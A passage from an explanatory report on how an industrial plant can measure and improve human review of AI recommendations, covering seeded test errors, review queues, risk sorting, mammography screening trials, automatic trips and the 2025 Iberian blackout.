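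The choice of errors largely determines the measured miss rate. In the coding experiment, a test with only billing tasks would have given a miss rate of 25%, and one with only the hardest task would have given 92%. The plant should start with mistakes its AI has really made, in roughly their real proportions, and add a few dangerous ones it has not made yet. For each seeded error, the test's designers write down which evidence reveals it, then give an expert who doesn't know the answer plenty of time to find the error. If the expert can't find it with the information on the reviewer's screen, the screen is at fault.

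A perfect score on a short test doesn't show that a reviewer rarely misses errors. If a reviewer's true miss rate is m, the chance of catching all n seeded errors is (1 − m)ⁿ. A reviewer who catches 20 out of 20 may still have a miss rate of about 14%, because someone with that rate would catch all 20 about 5% of the time. To show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 5%, a reviewer must catch 59 out of 59.

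Many good reviewers would fail to meet that standard. Someone who misses 2% of errors has only a 30% chance of catching 59 in a row. A longer test can allow a few misses and still show that the miss rate is below 5%.

| Seeded errors | Misses allowed | Chance that a reviewer with a 2% miss rate passes |
|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 30% |
| 93 | 1 | 44% |
| 181 | 4 | 70% |

If the example plant added one seeded error every 200 minutes, or about 7 a day, it would have 59 in a little over eight days. If five people shared the reviewing equally, each would need about six weeks to see 59. Pooling everyone's results is quicker, but the average could hide one person who misses a third of the errors.

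Seeded errors also take up reviewers' time. One every 200 minutes adds 2.4 minutes of work an hour, which raises a single reviewer's utilisation from 0.8 to 0.84 and the average wait from 32 minutes to 42. A plant with one overloaded reviewer should fix the staffing before it starts testing, because the seeded errors would add to the load under which the reviewer is tested.

Seeding also changes the miss rate it is meant to measure. At this rate, reviewers would see a wrong recommendation in about 6.7% of cases instead of 2%, and people are better at finding things that are more common. The measured miss rate is therefore probably lower than the rate before the test began. If the plant stops seeding after a good result, the miss rate may rise again without anyone noticing. Continuing to seed at the same rate avoids this because reviewers keep working under the conditions that were tested.

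### Running the test without moving a valve

A training simulator is the safest place for seeded errors that would be dangerous if anyone acted on them. It is also the only reasonable place to test how reviewers handle an upset, because a test during a real one would distract them from the emergency. But reviewers in a simulator know they are being tested, so they are likely to check more than they would on a quiet night shift.

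On the live system, the plant can use a held queue, where approved recommendations wait in a separate program before anything reaches the controller. That program has a list, hidden from the reviewer, of which recommendations are seeded. It passes on the real ones and discards the rest. The seeded recommendations should also contain no command, so that a fault in the program can't send one to a valve. Anthropic's experiment used the same principle. It changed only the text that testers saw, and approving that text could not run anything dangerous.

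A reviewer who believes a seeded recommendation may act on it in ways the software can't block, such as phoning a colleague and asking them to close a valve by hand. Live tests should therefore use only errors that would do little harm if carried out, and the screen should reveal the test as soon as the reviewer decides. A supervisor needs to be able to cancel a seeded recommendation at any time, and the system should stop adding them when alarms build up or when real recommendations are waiting.

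Reviewers should know that the plant seeds errors, but not when. If the plant hid the practice and someone discovered it, trust would probably be destroyed, and the plant would have to explain which of its past warnings were real. If managers discipline reviewers for single misses, reviewers have a reason to warn each other about the current set of errors, and the test then measures how well they share information rather than how well they catch errors.

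The plant must also count refusals of sound recommendations in the same period, because a reviewer who refused everything would catch every seeded error. To find out whether faster review is safe, the owner can run the test at both speeds, such as 8 and 5 minutes per check, with the same mix of errors.

### Review times, reasons and overrides

Review times can reveal the most obvious failures to check a recommendation. If a competent check takes 8 minutes on average, a reviewer who approves after 20 seconds almost certainly did not do one. In the coding experiment, participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on silent-defect tasks when they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes when they missed it, but some of that difference was time spent fixing the defect. A long review may also include an interruption, such as a phone call, and reviewers who know that managers look at the times can leave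 the screen open.

Counting clicks and keystrokes is a worse test. When participants caught a silent defect, they had spent 62% of their time not typing, presumably because they were reading or thinking, compared with 43% when they missed it. Eye movements and heart rate did not reliably distinguish caught defects from missed ones. Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were somewhat useful when compared with the same person's other ratings, although finding a defect may itself make people feel thorough.

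Written reasons help if they name evidence that did not come from the AI. Identical reasons are a warning sign that approval has become automatic. But reviewers can copy a good reason from last week or ask a chatbot to write one. They can also cite the right evidence and misread it, as participants did in 5 of the 35 cases where their own check had exposed the defect. Asking for a reason on a random 1 in 20 approvals avoids the bottleneck that asking for one every time would cause. If a reason takes 4 minutes to write, this adds an average of only 12 seconds per approval.

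Override quality is the share of refusals that were right. The plant can't learn this from results because it never carried out the refused recommendations. Instead, a second expert has to judge the same evidence without knowing what the first one decided. A reviewer who refuses only the most obvious errors would score 100% and still miss all the subtle ones.

To find those misses, the second expert would also have to recheck approvals. If the reviewer misses half of all errors, about 1 approval in 100 is wrong, so rechecking 300 approvals would take 40 hours and find about three wrong ones. Seeded errors give far more information per hour, but rechecking can find kinds of error that nobody thought to seed. A plant with expert time to spare would benefit from using both.

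### What helps reviewers catch more

Reviewers can get better at catching errors. In the coding experiment, participants saw the results of their first three programs before starting the second round, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. Their checks found more defects, although they did not check more often. Some of the gain may have come from practice, and expecting further traps probably helped. The result is still encouraging for plants, because showing reviewers which errors they missed takes only a few minutes.

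People also look harder at some requests than at others. Claude Code's users approve nearly every individual action, but they reject 39% of the plans it presents before starting work. Many of those rejections may be changes of mind rather than caught errors. Still, a person plausibly engages more with one proposal covering the next hour than with six small adjustments.

Most laboratory attempts to help people find rare targets have failed. Telling searchers which parts of the picture they had not looked at made no difference. Filming them improved detection generally, but they still missed rare targets more often than common ones. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* summarises seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried. Forcing people to respond more slowly did not help, and neither did having them search in pairs. An "approve" button that stays grey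 for two minutes may therefore add very little safety for the delay it causes.

The remedy that worked was a burst of frequent targets with feedback, though it also increased false alarms. Becker and colleagues tested spreading the extra targets out. They had 102 students look for a letter T among 12 shapes, in blocks of 250 searches where one search in ten contained a target. One version added 50 searches that always contained a T and told the students afterwards where it was. In this version, students found significantly more of the ordinary targets, with no significant rise in false alarms. Across this version and a burst version, searches in which students found no target took about 3.0 seconds instead of 2.8, or 8% longer.

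Later experiments in the same series found that the benefit came mainly from making targets seem more common and applied mostly to targets resembling the extra ones. Seeding errors at a plant should therefore improve detection as well as measure it, but a plant that seeds only sensor-drift errors will mostly train its reviewers to find errors of that kind.

Asking reviewers to commit to their own answer before they see the AI's should reduce anchoring, but it takes longer and may not improve accuracy. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* describes a study in which people under time pressure responded faster when they saw the AI's recommendation first, and were about as accurate as those who saw it after making an initial decision. A plant could require an initial decision only when the recommended action can't be undone.

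The obvious alternative to seeding errors is a second, independent reviewer. Double checking reduced people's tendency to miss rare targets in some experiments and not in others. But *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases did not lead to more cancers being detected than having two people read each scan. At the invented plant, a second check of every recommendation would take another 48 minutes of expert time every hour, compared with 2.4 minutes for the seeded errors.

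## Which ways of speeding up review are worth paying for

A plant loses time before the AI detects a fault, while the recommendation waits for a reviewer, and during the review. The options a plant can pay for shorten different parts of this delay, and each makes errors harder to catch in a different way.

| What the money buys | Delay it shortens | Main cost | How it can harm detection |
|---|---|---|---|
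| More reviewers | Wait | Four or five full-time people per extra post | New reviewers may know the plant less well |
| Shared remote team | Wait | A fraction of a post per plant, plus reliable links | Experts may not know that day's local conditions |
| Better evidence on screen | Check | Software and connections to plant records | Reviewers may look only at what the screen offers |
| Automatic pre-checks | Almost none | Engineering and upkeep | Reviewers may trust whatever passes |
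| Sorting by risk | Wait | Building and testing the sorting method | Errors in the low-risk group get little or no check |
| Training | Check, slightly | Reviewers' time away from the queue | Practice on one kind of error may not help with others |
| Earlier fault detection | Time before the AI notices | Sensors and a forecasting model | Earlier forecasts may be wrong more often |

### What a minute of checking is worth

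Comparing these options requires an estimate of how many errors a shorter check misses. In their queue model, Bartolucci and Vivo assume that the chance of an error surviving a check falls quickly at first and then levels off. Adapted to the invented plant, their curve is

miss rate = 0.1 + 0.9 × e^(−k × review minutes)

With no check, the miss rate is 1. The 0.1 is the share of errors that no reviewer could find from the control room, such as those caused by a drifted sensor with no second sensor to compare it with. The constant k, which Bartolucci and Vivo call verification skill, determines how quickly a reviewer finds the rest. These values are invented, and nobody seems to have measured such a curve for plant reviewers.

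With k = 0.25, reviewers miss 22% of errors in an 8-minute check and 43% in a 4-minute check. They find 20% of the errors in the first minute and only about 3% in the eighth. If a tool doubled k, for example by showing the second sensor's trend and the open work permits beside the recommendation, reviewers could cut the check from 8 minutes to 4 and still miss 22%. Two plants could therefore both report 4-minute reviews while the one without the tool missed about twice as many errors.

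### Why the timeout default decides what speed is worth

In the invented plant, a single reviewer finishes 39% of checks within 20 minutes and finds the error in 78% of cases. If the plant carries out unreviewed recommendations, the reviewer stops a wrong one only by finishing in time and finding the error, which happens 31% of the time. If the plant holds unreviewed recommendations, a wrong one takes effect only when the reviewer finishes in time but misses the error, which happens 9% of the time.

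The table applies the same calculation to three ways of speeding up review.

| Arrangement | Late | Miss rate | Carry out by default: wrong ones stopped | Hold by default: wrong ones carried out | Hold by default: right ones done in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer, 8-minute checks | 61% | 22% | 31% | 9% | 39% |
| One reviewer, hurried to 4 minutes | 5% | 43% | 54% | 41% | 95% |
| Two reviewers, 8-minute checks | 12% | 22% | 69% | 20% | 88% |
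| One reviewer, better tool, 4 minutes | 5% | 22% | 74% | 21% | 95% |

When the plant carries out unreviewed recommendations, all three changes improve safety. Even hurrying helps, because a thorough check can't stop a recommendation that the plant has already carried out. But a single reviewer without the tool peaks at about 56%, at a little under 5 minutes per check.

When the plant holds unreviewed recommendations, the slow reviewer lets through the fewest wrong ones, mainly because so many are held, including about 86 of the 141 right ones each day. Faster review then increases production but makes the plant somewhat less safe. A second reviewer lets the plant carry out 69 more right recommendations a day, and one more wrong one about every three days. Roughly 220 extra right actions for each extra wrong one is an excellent trade if the AI is saving steam, but a poor one if a wrong action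 could injure someone. Hurrying the reviewer is worse than using the better tool, because it gets as many right recommendations carried out but lets through about four more wrong ones a week.

The same arithmetic helps to choose the default. Among unreviewed recommendations, 49 are right for each one that is wrong, so carrying them out makes sense if a wrong action does less than 49 times the harm of failing to take a right one. A wrong shutdown loses some production, while failing to shut down when necessary could destroy a vessel, so an unreviewed shutdown should normally go ahead. Repressurising a line that a crew may be working on should wait for review. A single default for the whole plant would be wrong for one of these actions, and "hold" is the safe choice only when the plant is safe if nothing changes.

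These figures are based on the simplifying assumptions that lateness and error are independent and that the reviewer never rejects a correct recommendation. In practice, wrong recommendations probably take longer to check and arrive more often during upsets, when the queue is longest.

The calculation also simplifies by using the miss rate for an average-length check, although the lateness figures assume that check times vary widely. Very short checks add far more misses than very long ones prevent. With that variation included, the shares of errors stopped under the carry-out default fall from 31%, 54%, 69% and 74% to 21%, 42%, 50% and 56%. The order of the options stays the same, and because the values are invented, that order is about as much as they can support.

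### Cheaper ways to get checks done in time

The next table gives the result of some other changes to the one-reviewer plant, again with invented values and the carry-out default.

| Change | Wrong recommendations stopped |
|---|---|
| None | 31% |
| Training that raises k by a quarter | 33% |
| Warning 12 minutes earlier | 43% |
| Expired recommendations leave the queue at once | 59% |
| Four plants pool their four reviewers | 59% |
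| A pre-check blocks half of the wrong recommendations | 65% |
| Four plants share five reviewers | 69% |

Removing expired recommendations is only a software change, and it does more than hurrying the reviewer.

Pooling reviewers can also shorten waits without adding wages. If four identical plants put their four reviewers on one shared queue, the average wait falls from 32 minutes to 6 and late decisions fall from 61% to 24%, because a reviewer whose own plant is quiet can take work from a busier one. Adding a fifth reviewer cuts late decisions to 11%, slightly better than if each plant had two reviewers of its own. Each plant would pay for about one extra full-time person, instead of the four or five needed to give it a second reviewer of its own.

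Those figures hold only if remote experts are as fast and accurate as local ones. If they needed 2 extra minutes per check to find out what was happening at the plant, the share of decisions made late would rise from 11% to 29%. If they still took 8 minutes but their unfamiliarity with the plant cut k from 0.25 to 0.15, they would stop 56% of wrong recommendations instead of 69%. A short handover note from each shift, listing open maintenance work and unreliable instruments, might prevent much of this loss at very little cost.

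A shared team also handles a burst from one plant better than local reviewers do, but it does worse when all the plants have bursts at once. If an upset at one plant produces ten recommendations at once, five available experts can review them all in 16 minutes, while two local reviewers would finish four by the deadline. But if a storm disturbs all four plants and produces 40 recommendations, the five experts can finish only ten in time, compared with 16 for eight local reviewers. Plants that share a power supply or a pipeline are therefore poor candidates for sharing reviewers.

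Unlike every other option in the table, pre-checks hardly shorten the queue, but they can block wrong recommendations even when the reviewer would have been late. A program might confirm that the data is recent, compare two sensors and look for an open work permit. If it blocks half of the wrong recommendations, it removes only 1% of the total, so the reviewer is almost as busy as before.

The errors that remain after a pre-check are rarer and probably subtler. In the coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, people missed most defects that an automatic check had passed. At the one-reviewer plant, a pre-check would still be an improvement even if the reviewer caught nothing, since it stops 50% of errors by itself. At a plant with two reviewers, who already stop 69%, it would do harm if they missed more than about 58% of the remaining errors.

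Training has little effect at an overloaded plant because most checks finish too late for skill to matter. With two reviewers, the same training would raise the share of bad recommendations stopped from 69% to 73%. It therefore makes sense to shorten the review queue before paying for training.

Earlier warning extends the deadline from 20 minutes to 32, but even then only 55% of checks finish in time. If acting on earlier evidence raised the share of wrong recommendations from 2% to more than about 2.4%, the plant would carry out more wrong actions than before. Buyers should therefore ask for the system's false-forecast rate before asking how many minutes it gains.

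A better screen is most valuable when it works for most recommendations. Bartolucci and Vivo derive the share of work that must take a faster route to make an overloaded queue stable. If the invented plant grew to 9 recommendations an hour, each hour's checks would take 72 minutes. A tool that saves 4 minutes per check would have to suit more than 3 of the 9 to bring the load below 60 minutes, and somewhat more to shorten the wait to a useful length.

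### Sorting by risk: the Swedish mammography trial

Breast screening offers unusually good evidence that sorting cases can save expert time. In Europe, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In a Swedish trial with 105,934 women, half had this standard reading. For the rest, an AI system sent low-risk images to one radiologist and high-risk images to two, and marked suspicious areas. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports 61,248 readings in the AI group and 109,692 in the other, a reduction of 44%. Screening detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.0 in the other, and false positives did not increase significantly.

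Detecting more cancers at screening doesn't prove that radiologists missed fewer dangerous ones. The trial's main test was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The difference could easily be due to chance. But the researchers had set out to rule out an increase of 20% or more, and they narrowly did, with a confidence interval from a 35% decrease to an 18% increase. Sensitivity, the share of cancers found at screening, was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without. Specificity, the share of healthy women correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups.

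Counts in ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) add up to 420 cancers in the AI group and 355 in the other, although the groups were almost the same size. Some of the extra cancers were probably slow-growing ones that would not have come to light within two years. Finding them adds to the rise in sensitivity without preventing an interval cancer, so the trial supports "no loss of detection" more firmly than a large gain. It also tested sorting and image marking together, so it can't show what sorting achieves alone. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* summarises results from Denmark and Germany, where screening with AI also detected more cancers, and Denmark's readers had a third less work.

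At least one radiologist still read every mammogram, so the trial supports reducing second checks but provides no evidence about removing a plant's only check. The equivalent at the invented plant would be a second check of only the riskiest 15% of recommendations, which would take about 7 minutes of expert time an hour instead of 48 for all of them.

The screening AI also rated images it had no part in producing, whereas a plant's AI might rate its own recommendations. If a drifted sensor led it to a wrong recommendation, the same error would also make that recommendation look safe. A separate model could sort the recommendations instead, or a fixed rule could sort them by what each action could damage. The rule would be cruder, but it wouldn't depend on the AI's confidence.

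Screening also produces much better data on mistakes. The AI's developers trained and tested it on more than 200,000 examinations from over ten countries, and the researchers could count missed cancers by following the women for two years. The invented plant has no such record of its AI's mistakes. Its recommendations also expire after 20 minutes, while mammograms can wait longer.

If the plant used sorting to skip review altogether, the result would depend heavily on how good the sorting was. Suppose half of all recommendations skip review and the reviewer spends 8 minutes on each of the rest. If the skipped half contains only a tenth of the errors, the plant stops 54% of wrong recommendations, up from 31%. If the sorting is no better than chance, the plant gains nothing for its money, because it stops only 30%.

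Even a system that sorts cases well may save less expert time than its buyer expects. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* (Hovda, Holen and Hofvind, 2026) reports that screening takes up only about 9% of radiologists' work at Norwegian breast centres, with a median reading time of 25 seconds. Replacing one of the two readers with AI would therefore save 4.5% of their total workload, or about 3.3 person-years across the country. Each woman recalled for further tests takes about an hour of a radiologist's time, so raising the recall rate from 3.2% to about 4.9% would cancel the saving. Local testing, integration and quality control also take time from specialists who are already scarce. A plant should likewise count the time operators spend after each refusal deciding what to do about the fault.

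### Deferring to experts who are busy or tired

Computer scientists study a more flexible version of sorting called learning to defer, in which a model either answers each case or hands it to a human expert. The basic rule is to hand over a case when the expert is more likely than the model to be right. This rule assumes that the expert is always available and equally good at any hour.

*Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) adds a queue of posts waiting for human review. Its setting is social media platforms such as Facebook, which has about 15,000 reviewers for 60 billion posts a month. Platforms often send a post to a reviewer if its estimated harm falls between two fixed thresholds. This sends too many posts when reviewers are busy and too few when they are idle. It also relies only on the average harm of each type of post, so a type that is usually harmless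 but very unpredictable may not get reviewed.

For each new post, their alternative compares the expected harm of relying on the model's decision for as long as people will see the post with the delay that one more review would impose on everything behind it. They estimate that delay from the number of similar posts already waiting. The post goes to a moderator only if the harm, suitably weighted, is larger than the delay. In their simulations, this did substantially better than rules that ignore congestion.

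A plant could reasonably copy this rule for recommendations about saving steam. Using it for dangerous actions would be a mistake, because it sends fewer cases to people as the queue grows, and queues at a plant grow during upsets. Lykouris and Weng also assume that reviewers always judge cases correctly. They point out that if nobody reviews a type of case, the model gets no feedback on its errors there, and this applies almost anywhere. A plant that exempts low-risk recommendations should therefore still send a random few of them to a reviewer.

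Experts also get worse as they tire. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists whose specificity fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. Its method estimates an expert's current reliability from recent results and sends the expert fewer cases when reliability drops. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) uses the number of cases the expert has already handled instead of recent results. On four sets of images, this second method's average accuracy was 1 to 3 percentage points higher than the best competing method's. When the simulated expert stayed fresh, sharing the work between the expert and the AI had no clear benefit over giving it all to one of them.

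Both teams simulated their experts, as did *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) in a test where experts' availability and accuracy changed together. Zhang and colleagues assume that every case is equally tiring and that nobody recovers during a session, even after a break. Mou and colleagues' method needs feedback soon after each decision on whether the expert was right, which a plant can get only from something like seeded errors.

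These methods also hand the decision to the AI when the expert is tired. At a plant, that would remove human approval towards the end of a hard shift, when people may need it most. It would be safer to use the same estimate to call in a second reviewer or to make the AI send fewer optional recommendations. Shorter turns at the review desk would cost less than either kind of software and need no estimate.

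### When a reviewer makes the result worse

All of these options assume that adding a person improves the AI's decisions, but experiments do not always support this. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. Combinations did better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). Hedges' g is roughly the gap between two averages, measured in standard deviations.

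People and AI together did better than either alone when the people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). In one experiment, the AI was 73% accurate at each of two tasks. People identified birds correctly 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. When judging whether hotel reviews were fake, they were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, which was less accurate than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are worse at a task are also worse at judging when to overrule the AI.

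In more than 95% of the systems studied, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, much as a plant reviewer does. But the experiments mostly measured overall performance, and a plant can benefit from review that lowers overall accuracy. Suppose the AI is right 98% of the time, and a reviewer catches 78% of its errors but also refuses 2% of its right recommendations. The share of wrong decisions rises from 2% to 2.4%, but the share of wrong actions the plant carries out falls from 2% to 0.44%. Whether that is an improvement depends on the consequences of a refusal.

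Critics have argued that the experiments gave people too little chance to learn. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed the same studies and found that human–AI combinations did better when participants learned whether their decisions had been right. AI explanations without this feedback were associated with performance losses. The studies being compared differed in many other ways, but the finding fits the coding experiment in which people caught more defects after seeing their earlier results. It also suggests that a plant shouldn't buy a system that displays AI explanations unless reviewers will also learn which of their approvals were wrong.

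A newer analysis of generative AI by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and read the studies. It included 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier set. People working with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35), though only 171 of the 1,955 results allow the second comparison. They did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. This mildly supports spending on pre-checks, which can compare twenty sensors in a second and leave the reviewer to phone the maintenance crew. The researchers caution that these comparisons don't establish causes.

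Explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone in the 2026 analysis, but made no significant difference in the 2024 one. The evidence for paying for explanations is therefore mixed, but a second sensor's reading is useful whether or not the AI explains its recommendations.

### Spending the money on something other than review

A better model is the obvious alternative to faster review. If the supplier halved the model's error rate to 1%, the invented plant with a single reviewer would carry out one wrong recommendation a day instead of two under the carry-out default. That is nearly as good as adding a second reviewer, which would reduce the figure to 0.9, and it requires no extra night staff. The better model looks even stronger under the hold default, where it would halve wrong actions from one every four days to one every eight. A second reviewer or a better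 screen would increase both production and wrong actions under that default.

Reviewers may respond to a better model by checking less. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes an experiment in which recruiters with higher-quality AI read job applications less carefully and performed worse than recruiters with deliberately imperfect AI. At the invented plant with two reviewers, halving the AI's errors would cut wrong actions from 0.9 a day to 0.45 if the reviewers stayed as careful, but wrong actions would rise to 1.4 if they stopped checking. An owner who buys a better model therefore needs to measure the miss rate again, even if the reviewers and their screens are the same.

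Under either default, every review option misses the 10% of errors that checking cannot find. For the few actions that could kill someone, the money is probably better spent on an independent trip that shuts the equipment down when a measurement reaches a set limit, since it works even when the reviewer is late or wrong.

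## Which decisions should not wait for human approval

Companies take decisions away from people for two reasons. Some dangers develop too fast for anyone to approve a response, which is why hazardous plants have independent trips that shut equipment down automatically. Other decisions, such as small adjustments to a steam valve, come so often and matter so little individually that approving each one takes more effort than it is worth.

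### Sorting decisions in advance

An owner should sort each type of decision before the AI goes live, because nobody will have time to do it during an upset. The sorting depends on the deadline, whether staff could undo a wrong action, how much harm it could do, and how well engineers can verify the automatic alternative.

1. Compare the deadline with the time a person needs on a bad day, including the queue and an unusually slow check. At the invented plant, 99% of checks finish within about 15 minutes, so a decision with a 10-minute deadline can't depend on approval even when there is no queue.
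2. If there is enough time, keep human approval for any action that could injure someone or cause damage that staff could not undo.
3. If there is enough time and a wrong action would be cheap and easy to undo, let the system act within fixed limits, unless approval prevents more harm than its delays cause.
4. If there is too little time, find an automatic action that puts the equipment in a safe state and that engineers can test beforehand. Give that action to a system independent of the AI.
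5. If no such action exists, change the process to gain time, for example by running at lower pressure or storing more cooling water. If that is impossible, don't run the process.

Staff can undo a mistake only if they notice it soon enough. For example, a wrong steam setting is irreversible in practice if it spoils the product within an hour but the laboratory result takes three hours.

In the invented plant, approval is probably not worth its delays for a cheap, reversible action such as changing a steam setting. With one reviewer and unreviewed recommendations held by default, approval stops 91% of wrong actions but also 61% of right ones. Since 2% of recommendations are wrong, sending one for approval prevents an average of 0.02 × 0.91 = 0.018 wrong actions and blocks 0.98 × 0.61 = 0.60 right ones. Approval is therefore worthwhile only if a wrong action does at least 33 times as much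 harm as missing a right one. With two reviewers, the threshold falls to about 7, before counting their wages. A wrong steam setting probably wastes about as much as a right one saves, so the ratio is about 1, well below both thresholds.

| Decision | Deadline | Can staff undo it? | Harm from a wrong action | Checking the automatic action | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maintenance order | Days or weeks | Usually, until a crew opens the machine | Needless repair, or danger to the crew | Hard without an inspection | A person approves |
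| Setpoint change within tested limits | Minutes | Usually | Wasted steam, spoiled product | Fixed limits in the local controller | The AI, with sample audits |
| Emergency shutdown | Seconds to minutes | Not quickly | Lost production, a risky restart | Tests of the sensors, logic and valve | An independent trip |
| Grid fault | Under a second to a few seconds | A line yes, a blackout no | Further disconnections | Simulation and checks of settings | Relays and automatic controls |

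A setpoint change goes to a person if it is outside the tested limits or could put a maintenance crew in danger. The AI may also handle part of a maintenance decision itself, such as booking an inspection, while an engineer decides whether to replace the machine.

An emergency shutdown should happen without approval, even though restarting may take days. The AI can help by recommending a shutdown before a measurement reaches its limit, but it should not be able to delay or cancel the emergency shutdown.

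### Relays, trips and the nuclear half hour

Power companies automated their fastest decisions long before anyone proposed using AI. A protective relay measures the current and voltage on a line and opens a circuit breaker when they indicate a fault, typically within about a tenth of a second. Engineers choose the settings in advance, and nobody approves each action.

A safety instrumented system does a similar job for a vessel or compressor, using sensors, a logic unit, and a valve or switch. Many plants fit three sensors and shut down when any two readings pass the limit, so one faulty sensor can neither cause a shutdown by itself nor prevent a necessary one.

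Engineers can estimate how often such a system will fail. If one sensor develops hidden faults at a rate of λ a year and staff test it every T years, the average chance that it won't work when needed is about λT/2. With one hidden fault every 50 years and a yearly test, that is 0.02 × 1/2 = 0.01, compared with the 0.1 that HSE considers typical for an operator. For three such sensors, of which two must work, the chance is about (λT)² = 0.0004. That figure holds only if the sensors fail independently, which they won't if all three connect to the same pipe and it blocks. The valve also has to close, and it is often the part most likely to fail once the sensors are this reliable.

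Nuclear regulators do not count on operators to act in the first minutes of a fault. In Britain, *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), guidance for inspectors at the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), calls for safety systems to respond automatically to faults that typically develop in less than 30 minutes. The plant should stay safe for about 30 minutes without any human action. ONR counts this time from when the plant alerts the operator. WENRA, the association of western European regulators, also uses 30 minutes but counts from the event that starts the fault. The International Atomic Energy Agency suggests allowing at least 30 minutes for actions in the control room and 60 minutes for work out in the plant.

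ONR acknowledges that the 30-minute figure is not based on a systematic analysis of how long operators need. Under the rule, designers must make the automatic systems big enough, on the premise that people make the most errors just after a fault begins, when they are under stress and facing many alarms. Licensees can argue for less time when the task is simple. ONR gives the example of a crane driver, who already controls the load and only ever has to stop. ONR judges exceptions for existing plants case by case.

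Operators can still act during the half hour. They may start a safety system early or repair one that has failed, but they should not be able to switch off one that is responding correctly.

American practice sets a time for each operator action. The NRC's *Item B-17* dates from 1978, when existing reactors relied on operators to respond to certain events, for example by switching the emergency cooling to a new water source after a pipe break. The American Nuclear Society's *Time Response Design Criteria for Nuclear Safety Related Operator Actions* (1984) sets tests for deciding whether an operator may perform an action or the plant needs automatic protection. The 2019 edition, *Time Response Design Criteria for Safety-Related Operator Actions*, covers how to calculate and validate the time each manual action takes. A newer edition replaced it in 2024.

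Under ONR's rule, the invented plant could not rely on human approval to save the vessel that loses its cooling. The AI displays its recommendation 2 minutes after the fault, so the designer could count on a person only from minute 32. But the process safety time is 30 minutes and the correction takes 8, so the valve has to start moving by minute 22. A chemical company doesn't have to follow nuclear rules, and its fault may be easier to diagnose than a reactor's. Still, a ten-minute shortfall is a good reason to install an automatic trip and use human review to avoid unnecessary trips.

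### Spain and Portugal in 84 seconds

The April 2025 blackout happened too quickly for human approval, but it also shows that automatic protection can make an outage worse. Power Magazine describes the sequence of events from the investigators' final report.

| Time | Seconds elapsed | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 12:32:00 | 0 | Voltage starts rising at many points on the grid |
| 12:32:57 | 57 | A transformer near Granada trips, disconnecting 355 MW of generation |
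| 12:33:16 | 76 | Another 727 MW disconnects near Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | 77 to 78 | Another 928 MW disconnects across several regions |
| 12:33:19 | 79 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | 81 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | 84 | The last link, a direct-current line to France, disconnects |

The generators had been holding the voltage down by absorbing reactive power, which flows back and forth on an alternating-current grid. Each time one disconnected, the voltage rose further and more generators disconnected. An 8-minute check would have taken nearly six times as long as the whole collapse.

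Those disconnections were automatic. Protection at some generators tripped at a lower voltage than the rules allowed, and some tripped instantly when a short delay would have let a brief spike pass. Each device protected its own equipment, but together the disconnections brought down the grid. The automatic scheme for disconnecting customers worked as designed but didn't help. Its designers had built it mainly for a shortage of generation, which lowers the grid's frequency. Cutting demand tends to raise the voltage, which was already too high.

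The investigators' advice to automate the shunt reactors addresses only part of the problem. Spain's grid operator, Red Eléctrica (2025), argued that the reactors had worked correctly, but that static equipment like this could not replace the continuous voltage control that some generators had failed to provide. Red Eléctrica has a stake in that view because its own staff switched the reactors. But the investigators also found that conventional generators had given ineffective voltage support, and ENTSO-E's diagram of causes shows both failures contributing to the collapse.

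People could have made the most useful decisions months earlier by checking the generators' protection settings against the rules. An expert's time is probably better spent on these checks than on standing by to approve a response.

### Warning a driver or braking for them

Cars provide the largest comparison between warning a person and acting automatically. *Effectiveness of forward collision warning and autonomous emergency braking systems* (Cicchino, 2017) compared police-reported crashes in 22 American states for cars with and without each system. The first two columns of figures cover crashes in which the car hit the vehicle ahead.

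| System | All such crashes | Those with injuries | Being hit from behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning only | −27% | −20% | −13% |
| Low-speed braking, no warning first | −43% | −45% | −12% |
| Warning plus braking | −50% | −56% | +20% |

For every 100 crashes that would happen without either system, 73 still happen with a warning and 50 with a warning and automatic braking, so adding the braking prevents nearly a third of the crashes that a warning alone does not. Drivers who pay for optional safety equipment may be more careful than others, and the low-speed figures come from comparing two Volvo models with other makers' luxury cars. But braking without a warning prevented more crashes than a warning without braking, which is hard to explain if drivers reliably respond to warnings in time.

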